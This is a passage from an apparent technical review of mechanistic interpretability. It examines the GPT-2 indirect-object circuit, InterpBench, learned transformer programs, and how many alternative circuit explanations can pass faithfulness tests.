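1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's contribution along one path with its value on a sentence with unrelated names, and measured the logit difference, which is Mary's raw score minus John's. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

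| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first appearance |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
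| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Supply the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues have fairly direct evidence for the name movers. They calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They are less sure why the negative name movers exist, but speculate that these heads make the model's wrong predictions less confident.

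### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The full model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three different names, so the averages carried no information about which name was repeated. They averaged separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact. The logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance.

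But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others, came within 0.1 of the full model. Judged by faithfulness alone, this circuit would therefore be the better one, even though it leaves out half the heads.

Wang and colleagues also tested completeness, because if a network has two separate routes to the answer, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful. To detect a missing route, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the remaining logit differences. The circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, while the 13-head circuit clearly failed. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to the removed set one at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. The 13-head circuit did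 about as badly in this search.

The circuit did better on minimality, the requirement that it contain nothing unnecessary. For every head in the circuit, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing that head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

They also tried adding an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model then scored John above Mary 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the model seems to depend on detecting repeated names. But when both names occur twice, the three-step algorithm removes both and has no answer left, while GPT-2 still favoured Mary about 77% of the time. Either the algorithm is incomplete or the model has another way of choosing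 between the names.

### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They looked for heads that now affected the output directly, and labelled eight of them backup name movers. Only four of these behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John".

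These heads show that ordinary training can produce redundancy of the kind Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected in InterpBench. They don't quite fit the strict definition of a backup route, because the heads that became the main contributors already had a slight effect before the removal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause could be dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but they did not test this.

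Some of the apparent compensation may not be a response to the missing heads. Two of the eight backup heads are in layer 9, as are two of the three name movers, and the third name mover is in layer 10. Heads only receive output from earlier layers, so removing the name movers can't change the output of these two backup heads, although it can change how much that output counts after the final normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which examines apparent self-repair in language models, excludes both heads from its test on this circuit for the same reason.

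The negative name movers also contributed to the recovery. After the name movers were removed, they lowered Mary's score by less, and one of them raised it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* lists that head as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word that earlier layers have already raised. Without the name movers, such a head has less to suppress, so the logit difference could partly recover without any other head taking over the name movers' function.

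### InterpBench's simplified version

Gupta and colleagues reduced the seven classes to three steps. The duplicate-token step returns the position where a repeated token first appeared, or −1 if no token repeats. The inhibition step returns the token at that position, and the name-mover step raises the scores of all names except that one. For the example sentence, these steps return the position of the first "John", then "John" itself, then "Mary".

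Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to train the indirect-object algorithm into a transformer with six layers and four heads per layer. Its residual stream has 64 dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. They applied the IIT and strictness losses only to the last token, and gave them ten times their usual weight relative to the ordinary loss on the other tokens.

In the models based on RASP programs, each variable has its own head or MLP. Here, each step has an entire layer, and the heads in that layer could divide the work in different ways. In the name-mover layer, for example, one head could attend to "Mary" and copy it, as in GPT-2, or one head could copy both names while another subtracts "John". Both designs would add the same vector to the residual stream, so swapping the whole layer couldn't distinguish them. The layer could also contain idle heads, or two heads that back each other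 up, because the strictness loss doesn't apply to aligned components. A researcher can use this model to check whether a method finds the right layers, but not whether it finds the right heads within them.

The simplification also changes what the inhibition step passes on. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2's S-inhibition heads send two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and that the position has the larger effect. They separated the two by replacing the output of these heads with their output on altered sentences. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm passes on only the name, so the two disagree about some of these swaps:

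| Sentence that supplies the inhibition output | InterpBench's algorithm | GPT-2's average logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| The original (Mary, John, John) | Mary | 3.55 |
| First name repeated instead (Mary, John, Mary) | John | −3.16 |
| Same order, different names (Anna, Tom, Tom) | Mary and John tie | 2.45 |
| First two names exchanged (John, Mary, John) | Mary | −0.99 |

In the last row, the repeated name is still John, so the algorithm rules out John and answers "Mary". In GPT-2, the heads now point to the position where Mary stands in the original sentence, and John gets the higher score on average. Under the obvious alignment, GPT-2 therefore does not implement the algorithm that Gupta and colleagues trained into the smaller model. Researchers who tried only the swap in the second row would have concluded that it does. Wang and colleagues' three steps are compatible with all four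 results because they don't specify how the model marks the repeated name.

### The same test on both networks

Gupta and colleagues measured node effects in both networks by swapping one component at a time between sentences. For GPT-2, they used 10,000 samples from the small model's training dataset.

| Node effect | InterpBench's IOI model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| In the circuit, median | 0.99 | 0.014 |
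| In the circuit, middle half | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.008 to 0.024 |
| Outside the circuit, median | 0.00 | 0.008 |
| Outside the circuit, middle half | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.007 to 0.008 |

In the small model, no component outside the circuit had an effect above 0.001, while the weakest one inside it had an effect of 0.48. In GPT-2, the average effect was 0.028 inside the circuit and 0.009 outside it, and some components outside had larger effects than some inside. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's computation may be more spread out or more redundant.

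But part of the contrast comes from the measure. Their formula counts every wrong answer after a swap, including those the model would have given anyway. This makes no difference for a model that is always right. GPT-2 prefers the wrong name 0.7% of the time on Wang and colleagues' sentences, so a head with no influence would score about 0.007 there. If the error rate was similar on Gupta and colleagues' sentences, most components outside the circuit had almost no effect when swapped alone. Subtracting 0.007 from both averages would make the effect inside the circuit about ten times the effect outside, instead of three times.

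The measure also counts a swap only if it makes the answer wrong. A head that contributes a third of GPT-2's logit difference can be important even if swapping it alone never changes which of the two names has the higher logit. The low scores inside the circuit therefore don't show that Wang and colleagues chose the wrong heads.

The first MLP is a bigger problem for anyone who uses this circuit as ground truth. Its node effect is 0.999, but Gupta and colleagues left it out of both averages because Wang and colleagues had not studied MLPs. It may only help to represent the names, since Wang and colleagues' test of the name movers starts from the residual stream after this layer. In that case, swapping its output would be much like swapping the words in the sentence, and it would belong in the circuit only if reading the input counts as part of the algorithm.

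At least some of the later MLPs matter too. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 still did the task well after they removed any single later MLP, but couldn't do it at all after they removed every MLP except the first.

The small model is expected to score better because SIIT trains it on almost exactly this test. Gupta and colleagues list results for zeroing the free components, and for ablating them all together, in their 16 main models but not in this one. Training also swapped only one free component at a time, so the small model could still contain backup routes.

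In the small transformer, the right components almost always change the answer and the others almost never do. GPT-2's components don't separate this clearly, and GPT-2 uses position where the planted algorithm uses names. If an automated method recovers the small model's three planted layers, that is therefore weak evidence that it would find the right circuit in GPT-2, and no evidence that GPT-2 works the same way as the small model.

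### Other circuits for the same task

Automated methods also differ in which parts of GPT-2 they rank highest. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) use CircuitKIT, their software library for finding and testing circuits, to run six discovery methods on the IOI task. One of them, CD-T, splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows the relevant part through the network. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of the model's performance, its circuit scored 0.894 when the remaining components took values from contrasting sentences and 1.000 when they were set to zero. But its 15 highest-ranked components were twelve MLPs and three attention heads, none of which were among the 15 published heads that Seth and colleagues used for comparison. Three gradient-based methods scored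 1.000 when the remaining components took values from contrasting sentences, and their top 15 included nine or ten of the published heads.

This result shows that two methods can produce high faithfulness scores while ranking very different components at the top. It doesn't establish that there are two entirely different circuits for the same behaviour, because Seth and colleagues compared only the top 15 components, while the faithfulness scores come from a much larger circuit. In their other experiments, the same setting kept about 70% of all components. For GPT-2's 156 heads and MLPs, that would be about 109, and a circuit that large probably includes some of the published heads. The high ranking of MLPs isn't necessarily a mistake either, since Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running throughout their main experiments.

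The heads that matter also vary between networks that do the task equally well. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six were right at least 98.9% of the time. The paper looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, meaning that replacing those heads' output with their output on another sentence usually makes the model give that sentence's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five models needed two each, though some of the five needed three when the swap had to succeed more than 95% of the time. In one model, the number changed from two to three and back during the second half of training. Even a perfect account of GPT-2 small's circuit might therefore not describe another network with the same design and nearly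 the same accuracy.

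## Learned transformer programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) turn a transformer into a program, the reverse of Lindner and colleagues' approach. They train the transformer on examples of inputs and correct answers, under restrictions that let a converter rewrite it afterwards as a Python program. The program includes every part of the network that can affect the answer. But the algorithm comes from training rather than from a person, and it is often one that no programmer would write.

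### A transformer made of discrete choices

As in Tracr, each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, and a categorical variable with k possible values is a one-hot vector. The stream starts with the token and the position, and every head or MLP appends one new variable without changing the others.

An attention head is defined by the choice of a query variable, a key variable, a value variable and a predicate. The predicate is a table that gives exactly one matching key value for each query value. The head attends to the nearest position with a match, or to the start token if there is none, and copies the value variable from there.

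The method also allows numerical heads, which add up numbers over all matching positions, and MLPs, which read two variables and return one. An MLP has a limited number of possible inputs, so the converter can list them all in a lookup table. Finally, a linear classifier adds up a score for each possible answer from the variables' values.

Gradient descent can't adjust a discrete choice directly, so during training the network uses a weighted blend of the options. Option i has a learned score $z_i$, and its weight in the blend is

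$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose two options have scores of 2 and 1. Ignoring the noise, their weights are 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3, but practically 100% and 0% at 0.01. Training lowers the temperature from 3 to 0.01, so the network explores mixtures early on and has nearly settled on single options by the end.

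Friedman and colleagues then keep only the most likely option for every choice. The converter writes each predicate in this discretised network as a function with a branch for each query value, merges branches that give the same result, and removes branches the program can never reach.

### One program, line by line

Their simplest example uses sequences of alternating letters and numbers. For each letter, the network has to return the number that followed the same letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. A network with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs learned this perfectly, judging by its accuracy on held-out data. Here is its program in shortened form, with simpler names:

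```
def match_1(query_position, key_position):
    if query_position in {1, 9}: return key_position == 0
    if query_position == 2:      return key_position == 1
    # similar branches for the other positions

head_1 = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, match_1), tokens)

def match_2(query_token, key_head_1):
    if query_token == "a": return key_head_1 == "a"
    # the same for b, c and d; other tokens match only padding

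head_2 = aggregate(select_closest(head_1, tokens, match_2), tokens)
```

The function `match_1` pairs almost every position with the one before it, so `head_1` holds the previous token. The function `match_2` pairs a letter with any earlier position where `head_1` holds that letter, which is the position just after the letter's previous appearance. The last line copies the token from there. On the input "a1b2a", the program computes:

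| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | a |
| head_1 | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 |
| head_2 | start | start | start | start | start | 1 |

At position 5, the letter "a" matches position 2, so `head_2` copies the 1 and the classifier returns it. At positions 1 and 3, the letters are new, so `head_2` defaults to the start token, which the classifier must map to "unknown".

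The program also predicts the results of interventions. If a researcher replaces the output of `head_1` with its output on "b1a2a", that output has "b" at position 2 and "a" at position 4. The final "a" then matches position 4, and the program's answer changes to 2. The network must also return 2, because the converter only rewrote the network's operations as a program.

The one irregularity in the code is that position 9 copies from position 0 instead of position 8. This is harmless because position 9 is the last one, so no later position can use what `head_1` writes there. The training data gave the network no reason to do anything sensible at that position, and a person can see the irregularity by reading the program.

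### Accuracy, input length and vocabulary

Friedman and colleagues trained programs for the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. Sequences had at most 16 tokens for the two parenthesis tasks. The other five tasks had sequences of at most 8 tokens and a vocabulary of 8. The accuracies are per token, so the share of completely correct sequences is lower.

| Task | Accuracy | Accuracy without numerical heads and MLPs | Lines of code after pruning |
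|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sequence | 99.79% | 99.75% | 713 |
| Count each token's occurrences | 100.0% | 83.20% | 160 |
| Count the tokens that occur equally often | 98.40% | 55.89% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 99.99% | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 64.13% | 666 |
| Check one kind of parenthesis | 99.30% | 99.43% | 892 |
| Check two kinds of parenthesis | 99.09% | 99.17% | 733 |

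Standard transformers did better on all of these tasks except the two counting tasks, where the built-in numerical heads may have given the programs an advantage.

Friedman and colleagues then increased the maximum length and the vocabulary to 16. Both kinds of network usually did worse with longer sequences, and worse still with a larger vocabulary, but the programs declined more. In the hardest setting, the gap between the two exceeded 50 percentage points.

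The number of possible programs probably explains part of this. A predicate maps each of k query values to one of k key values, so a single head has $k^k$ possible predicates, which is about 17 million when k is 8 and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ when k is 16. Listing a key for each query value also limits a program to the lengths it was trained on. A predicate that lists positions 0 to 7 has no rule for position 8, whereas a RASP program for the same task can work at any length.

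The method also worked on ordinary text. In named entity recognition, where the network has to label people, places and organisations, the program had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gave each word its most frequent label. In four text classification tasks, the programs' scores ranged from 3 points below the standard transformer's to 0.7 above. On three of these tasks, a classifier that ignored word order came within 1.2 points of the program, so they are weak evidence of a learned algorithm.

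### Shortcuts in the code

Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program with more than 99% accuracy and found that it uses various heuristics instead of the counting method in Tracr's `sort_unique`. For the first two output positions, one head checks whether the sequence contains a 1, and if so, the classifier raises the score of 1. For the next four positions, the head checks for a 4, and the classifier raises the score of 4 if it is present.

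This guess is sensible because small numbers tend to come early in a sorted sequence, but it's wrong for the input 0, 1, 0, where the first two outputs should both be 0. Other parts of the program have to outweigh this head's contribution, so the correct answer depends on the sum of many scores rather than on a sorting step.

The restrictions make the counting method difficult. A head that selects all smaller tokens needs to match several key values for each query value, but a predicate allows only one. When Friedman and colleagues relaxed this rule in preliminary experiments, the networks performed about as well but were harder to understand.

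One program, trained to count how many distinct tokens occur as often as each token in a sequence, contains a shortcut that depends on the length limit. One head counts how often the current token occurs, and an MLP checks whether that count exceeds 1. If it does, the classifier favours an answer of 1 or 2, because few distinct tokens can each occur more than once in a short sequence. In "aabbccd", three letters occur twice, so the right answer for "a" is 3, but the shortcut still favours 1 or 2.

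Checking parentheses may not require a running total either. The programs without numerical heads or MLPs were right more than 99% of the time on strings of up to 16 tokens.

Many learned programs are also much larger than necessary. Weiss and colleagues' solutions for sorting and reversing need two layers and one head, while the best learned programs have three layers with eight heads each. Before pruning, the program for the task with one kind of parenthesis had 9,975 lines. These programs can therefore also contain redundant heads and backup routes, but a reader can trace them in the code with a debugger. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that a large program may be a collection of individually understandable features rather than a single understandable algorithm.

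Part of the computation is also still numerical. The classifier's scores are ordinary learned weights, and the sorting program's roughly 300 lines don't include them. Someone who reads only the predicates will know what each head retrieves but not how the program settles conflicts between heads.

### Tracing errors

Because the program and the network are equivalent, a mistake in the program is also a mistake in the network. One circuit for two kinds of parentheses copies the previous token and uses a lookup table to assign the value 13 to mismatched pairs, such as "{)". A head in the next layer then searches for 13, but the printed predicate shows that at position 3 it searches for 4 instead. The mismatch in the string "({)" occurs at position 3, so this circuit doesn't report it there. Unless another part of the program does, the answer is wrong.

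The entity recognition program has a rule that raises the score for a place name after words such as "at" and "In". This helps with "at Wimbledon" but would push "at Microsoft" towards the wrong label. Friedman and colleagues found the rule by listing the features whose weights differ most between places and organisations, which the program often has to tell apart, and then reading the code behind them.

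Reading the code doesn't explain why training failed to find a better program, so they investigated this separately for the reversal task. A short solution exists. One head finds the position of the end token, an MLP subtracts the current position from it, and another head fetches the token at the resulting position. With a length and vocabulary of 16, a two-layer network could represent this solution but didn't learn it. Friedman and colleagues then started training with parts of the solution already in place:

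| What training still had to find | Accuracy with three random seeds |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| Only the MLP's internal weights and the classifier | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Those, and which variables the MLP reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| Those, and the first head's predicate | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| Those, and which variables the first head reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
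| Those, and the second head's predicate | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| Those, and which variables the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

In the last five rows, "those" means only the MLP's internal weights and the classifier. The network can clearly represent the solution, so the difficulty is in finding it. Friedman and colleagues say that a single randomly initialised attention component is enough to make training fail. That claim is too strong for the first head's predicate, but it fits the other three.

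### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, relax the method in three ways. Their training gradually replaces the softmax-style blend with sparsemax, a function that can give unwanted options a weight of exactly zero. They add positional information to the numerical variables, which then no longer have to be whole numbers. And they combine each categorical head's predicate with a second kind of attention, based on continuous scores:

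$$A = g\,A_{\text{predicate}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}$$

A small network sets the gate g between 0 and 1, depending on how far the predicate's attention differs from a reference distribution.

On several tasks, they report higher accuracy than they got by rerunning the original method. For listing tokens by frequency, accuracy rose from 76.44% to 80.80% and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. For counting equally frequent tokens, accuracy rose from 66.78% to 91.81%, still below the 98.40% Friedman and colleagues reported. Larger inputs remained difficult. Accuracy on reversal fell from 99.99% to 83.11% when the length doubled to 16, and to 59.35% when the vocabulary doubled too.

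The printed program may leave out part of the network. Lai-Dang and colleagues describe the extraction as essentially unchanged, but their printed examples contain predicates and no gate or score function. Suppose the predicate selects position 2, the continuous scores select position 4, and the gate is 0.4. The network gives position 4 more weight, while a program with only the predicate copies from position 2. The conversion is exact only if the gate always ends up favouring the predicate's choice or if the program includes the gate and the scores.

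Friedman and colleagues had warned that score-based attention would make programs longer, because each query would need a ranking of all the keys. They also warned that learned numerical inputs might make it impossible to list everything an MLP can receive. The programs in the new paper are shorter, but its definition of a line of code does not cover the gate or the score function. Its main comparisons are of accuracy and program length, neither of which measures how often the program and the network agree.

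Shorter code isn't necessarily closer to the intended algorithm. In the program for counting equally frequent tokens, one head makes positions 0, 3 and 4 copy from position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 copy from position 6. Lai-Dang and colleagues present this grouping as an improvement in readability. But the correct answer for a token depends only on how often the tokens occur, so the textbook method doesn't need a head that copies from fixed positions.

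### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) present the Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code*. It works with ordinary numbers instead of categories, and its residual stream is a list of variables that each hold a single number. Attention heads only fetch numbers from other positions, small MLPs each combine two numbers into one, and a final linear layer adds up the results. As before, training lowers a temperature until each component reads a definite set of variables.

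A converter can't list every possible input when the inputs are continuous, so Zhang and colleagues fit a description to each component:

1. For a head, they check whether it usually attends to a fixed distance back, or to the largest or smallest number in a recent window.
2. For an MLP, they record inputs and outputs on validation data and use PySR, a program that searches for formulas, to find one that fits.
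3. They drop variables with small weights in the final layer and work backwards from the rest to assemble the program.

They tested the method on 24 tasks with whole-number answers and 5 with continuous ones. On 20 of the 24, accuracy was 1.00 after rounding. The failures included dividing a binary number by 3 (0.67) and simulating motion in a magnetic field (0.02).

For the parity of two bits, x and the previous bit p, the program has a formula for one MLP and a weighted sum of four variables. Zhang and colleagues simplify it to x + p − 2xp, which is exactly 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same. With its printed coefficients, the original program only approximates these values, returning about 0.006, 0.995, 0.995 and −0.014 for the four possible inputs. It also has two heads that both fetch the previous bit.

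This redundancy increases with network size. A network with four layers, each with four heads and four MLPs, needed 78 lines just to add the last two numbers. Penalising large weights in the final layer reduced this to 22.

Researchers can influence which algorithm the network learns, although they don't specify it here either. For a simulated spring, the network normally learns $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. When Zhang and colleagues blocked its access to the two most recent values of y, it learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$. Replacing $y_{t-1}$ in the first rule with $y_{t-2} - y_{t-3} + x_{t-1}$ gives the second, so the two rules are equivalent.

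Some programs also depend on how the task is laid out. The program that computes a running total adds the latest total to the number nine positions back. This presumably works only because every training sequence has ten inputs followed by ten outputs.

### How a fitted program can differ from the network

Each step of this extraction can leave something out. If a head attends to the previous token 95% of the time and to another token otherwise, the program may describe it as always fetching the previous one, which omits what the network does in the other cases. Pruning small weights from the final layer can also remove something that matters if there are enough of them. Zhang and colleagues compared programs with and without this pruning on three tasks and found no loss of accuracy.

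Some of the heads examined fit neither attention pattern. In the program for the "and" of two bits, no other part uses the output of one such head, so the head can safely be left out. Because the connections are discrete, this is stronger evidence that the head does not matter than a failed attempt to find an effect.

A formula can match an MLP on every recorded input and still be a different function. In the same "and" program, the formula for one MLP divides by the second bit minus 0.52. The program gives the right answer for all bits of 0 and 1. But if a researcher mean-ablates the second bit by replacing it with 0.5, the program with its printed coefficients returns about −5.9 when the first bit is 1 and about 6.1 when it is 0. An MLP made of linear steps and ReLUs can't produce such a spike near 0.52, because it has no division. The program therefore describes the network's behaviour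 on ordinary inputs but not under this intervention.

Zhang and colleagues report the root-mean-square error (RMSE) as a measure of how faithful the extraction is, but it seems to measure the distance from the correct answers. In binary division by 3, the network's mean squared error in training was 0.220, whose square root, 0.469, equals the reported RMSE. For the magnetic task, the two figures are nearly the same, at 10.58 and 10.6. An error measured against the network's outputs would be near zero for a perfect copy, even if both the network and the copy did the task badly.

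If the program and the network are both almost perfect on the tested inputs, they must agree on almost all of them. On tasks the network fails, accuracy doesn't establish agreement, because the program could be wrong in different ways. Comparing their outputs directly, on ordinary inputs and after the same swaps of intermediate variables, would show how closely they match.

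## Small networks in which every candidate explanation can be checked

The tests so far have compared a network with one program or one circuit at a time. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many different explanations of the same network would pass such tests. They trained networks small enough for a computer to try a very large share of the candidate explanations, and nearly always found more than one that passed. Many of these are equivalent explanations stated differently, but some of the ambiguity is real, and it affects what researchers can conclude from planting an algorithm in a network.

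### Two ways to search

The networks have two inputs, two hidden layers of equal size, and one output for each logic gate they have to compute. The main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. Méloux and colleagues trained the networks only to give the right answers, then searched each one in two ways.

The circuit-first search runs every possible subnetwork with everything else deleted and keeps those that never make a mistake. It then tries to read each neuron in a surviving circuit as a logic gate. It picks a threshold, counts activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and checks whether some gate would produce these values from the values of the neurons before it. It doesn't swap any activations.

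The algorithm-first search starts with a list of formulas that compute XOR from "and", "or" and "not". For each formula, it tests ways to align the intermediate steps with neurons and keeps those that pass every interchange intervention (an IIA of 100%).

In one network with three neurons per hidden layer, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. The other search covered only two formulas, tried by hand. Both passed, with 159 alignments in total.

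### One XOR network in detail

A second network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, which has four hidden neurons. Their thresholds imply that each neuron has three levels of activation. Here 01 means that the first input is false and the second is true:

| Neuron | Inputs, from lowest to highest activation | Meaning with the lower threshold | Meaning with the higher threshold |
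|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 11; 01 and 10; 00 | Not both true | Neither true |
| Layer 1, second | 11; 01 and 10; 00 | Not both true | Neither true |
| Layer 2, first | 01 and 10; 00; 11 | Both or neither true | Both true |
| Layer 2, second | 11; 00; 01 and 10 | Not both true | Exactly one true |

The activations of both neurons in layer 1 fall as the number of true inputs rises, so a researcher can label either neuron "not both" or "neither", depending on where they set the threshold. The same choice in layer 2 determines where XOR first appears. With the higher threshold, the second neuron already computes XOR and the output can copy it, whereas with the lower one the output has to compute XOR itself, for instance by negating the first neuron's "both or neither".

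The 24 interpretations come from only six ways of placing the thresholds. Each of the six has four versions, which differ only for combinations of values that no input produces. For example, suppose the first layer 2 neuron represents "both or neither" and the second represents "not both". In one version, the output is true whenever the first neuron is 0. In another, the second neuron must also be 1. The two versions disagree only when both neurons are 0, which never happens on an ordinary input. But a researcher can create this case by running the circuit on 01 and replacing the second neuron's value with the one it has on 11. The circuit's output must then contradict one of the versions. The figure of 114,230 therefore includes many interpretations that a few such swaps would eliminate.

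The algorithm-first search does use swaps, and it left far fewer candidates for this network. Of 56 formulas, four passed, with 12 alignments in total. Two of the four formulas, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same algorithm with 0 and 1 exchanged in the intermediate steps, and their alignments use the same neurons. The other two form a similar pair that checks twice whether at least one input is true.

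The two pairs can't both be right if the swaps followed the published definition. Both pairs have an alignment in which the third neuron of layer 1 holds "at least one". If 00 is the base, 01 is the source, and only that neuron is swapped, the first formula returns true, because the inputs in the base aren't both true. The third formula returns false, because its other half still has the base's values. The network can only return one of these answers, so either the experiment carried out the swaps differently or one pair passed by mistake. On this reading, the four formulas reduce to one algorithm, although it still fits the network in more than one place. For example, either the first or the third neuron of layer 1 can hold "at least one" in the first formula.

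### How the counts change

Larger networks had many more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation. These counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits. But two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations, so the counts also exaggerate how many different mechanisms there might be.

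Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. This makes sense because each neuron then has to do more computation. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The number of algorithms that passed hardly changed, at 2.70 without noise and 2.56 with it. Training to a much lower loss reduced the number of algorithms only modestly.

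They also trained a larger network to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only the last part, which has layers of three neurons, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. This suggests that the problem persists in larger networks, though the result concerns only circuits and not what they compute.

### What this means for a planted algorithm

A planted network that passes every swap is compatible with its specified algorithm, but it may also be compatible with others. The researcher at least fixed the alignment before training, rather than searching thousands of alignments for one that happened to pass. Strict training (SIIT) narrows the possibilities further, as a constructed example shows.

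Suppose a network for XOR has three neurons. Neurons a and b are both 1 if at least one input is true and 0 otherwise, and m is the number of true inputs. The network answers "true" if a + b − m is at least 1. The specification is "at least one, and not both", and the alignment assigns "at least one" to a and "not both" to m, leaving b free. For base 01:

| What takes its value from the source | Source | a + b − m | Network's answer | Required answer |
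|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | True | True |
| a | 00 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | False | False |
| m | 11 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | False | False |
| b | 00 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | False | True |

Swaps of a and m give the required answer for every base and source, so the IIA is 100%. By symmetry, it would also be 100% if b held "at least one" and a were free. The strictness test rejects both alignments because the neuron each one leaves out can change the answer. It accepts the alignment that assigns "at least one" to a and b together, so in this network the test determines where the variable is.

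The swaps don't settle what m holds. A different specification could set m to the number of true inputs and return true when m is 1. In this version m has three possible values instead of two, but the answers still agree after every swap.

More generally, if swapping a free component never changes the answer, no rival algorithm can have an important variable stored in that component alone, because some swap of an important variable must change the answer. Any rival must use the aligned components or a group of free ones that form a backup route. Strict training therefore excludes many rivals located elsewhere in the network, but not those that relabel the variables, describe them in more or less detail, or divide the work differently inside a component. There could be many rivals of the last kind when the component is a whole attention head or layer, as in InterpBench.

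Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation should include a justification for leaving components out. We can't tell from their counts how much this would help, because they trained the networks only on right answers. Repeating the enumeration on strictly trained networks of the same size would test this directly.

### When the alignment does the computing

With an ordinary network, researchers don't know the alignment and have to search for it. One common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns to rotate a layer's activations until each variable has its own dimensions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens when the search can use more complicated maps. It proves that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

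1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself, leaving the network only to read out the result. By the second condition, the activations always identify the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. A swap may then produce a combination of variables that no input gives. The map can translate this combination into any activation, and by the third condition, there is one that makes the network give the required answer.

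The paper also tested whether such maps can be learned. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. With rotations, the IIA for the two algorithms that compute an intermediate equality fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer contains the variables. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights.

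For the indirect-object task, the paper used Pythia, a family of language models, and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable is the order of the names. Non-linear maps gave near-perfect IIA for untrained models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so the fifth condition evidently isn't necessary in practice. For the largest model, IIA with the most complex map stayed near 100% throughout training, while IIA with rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

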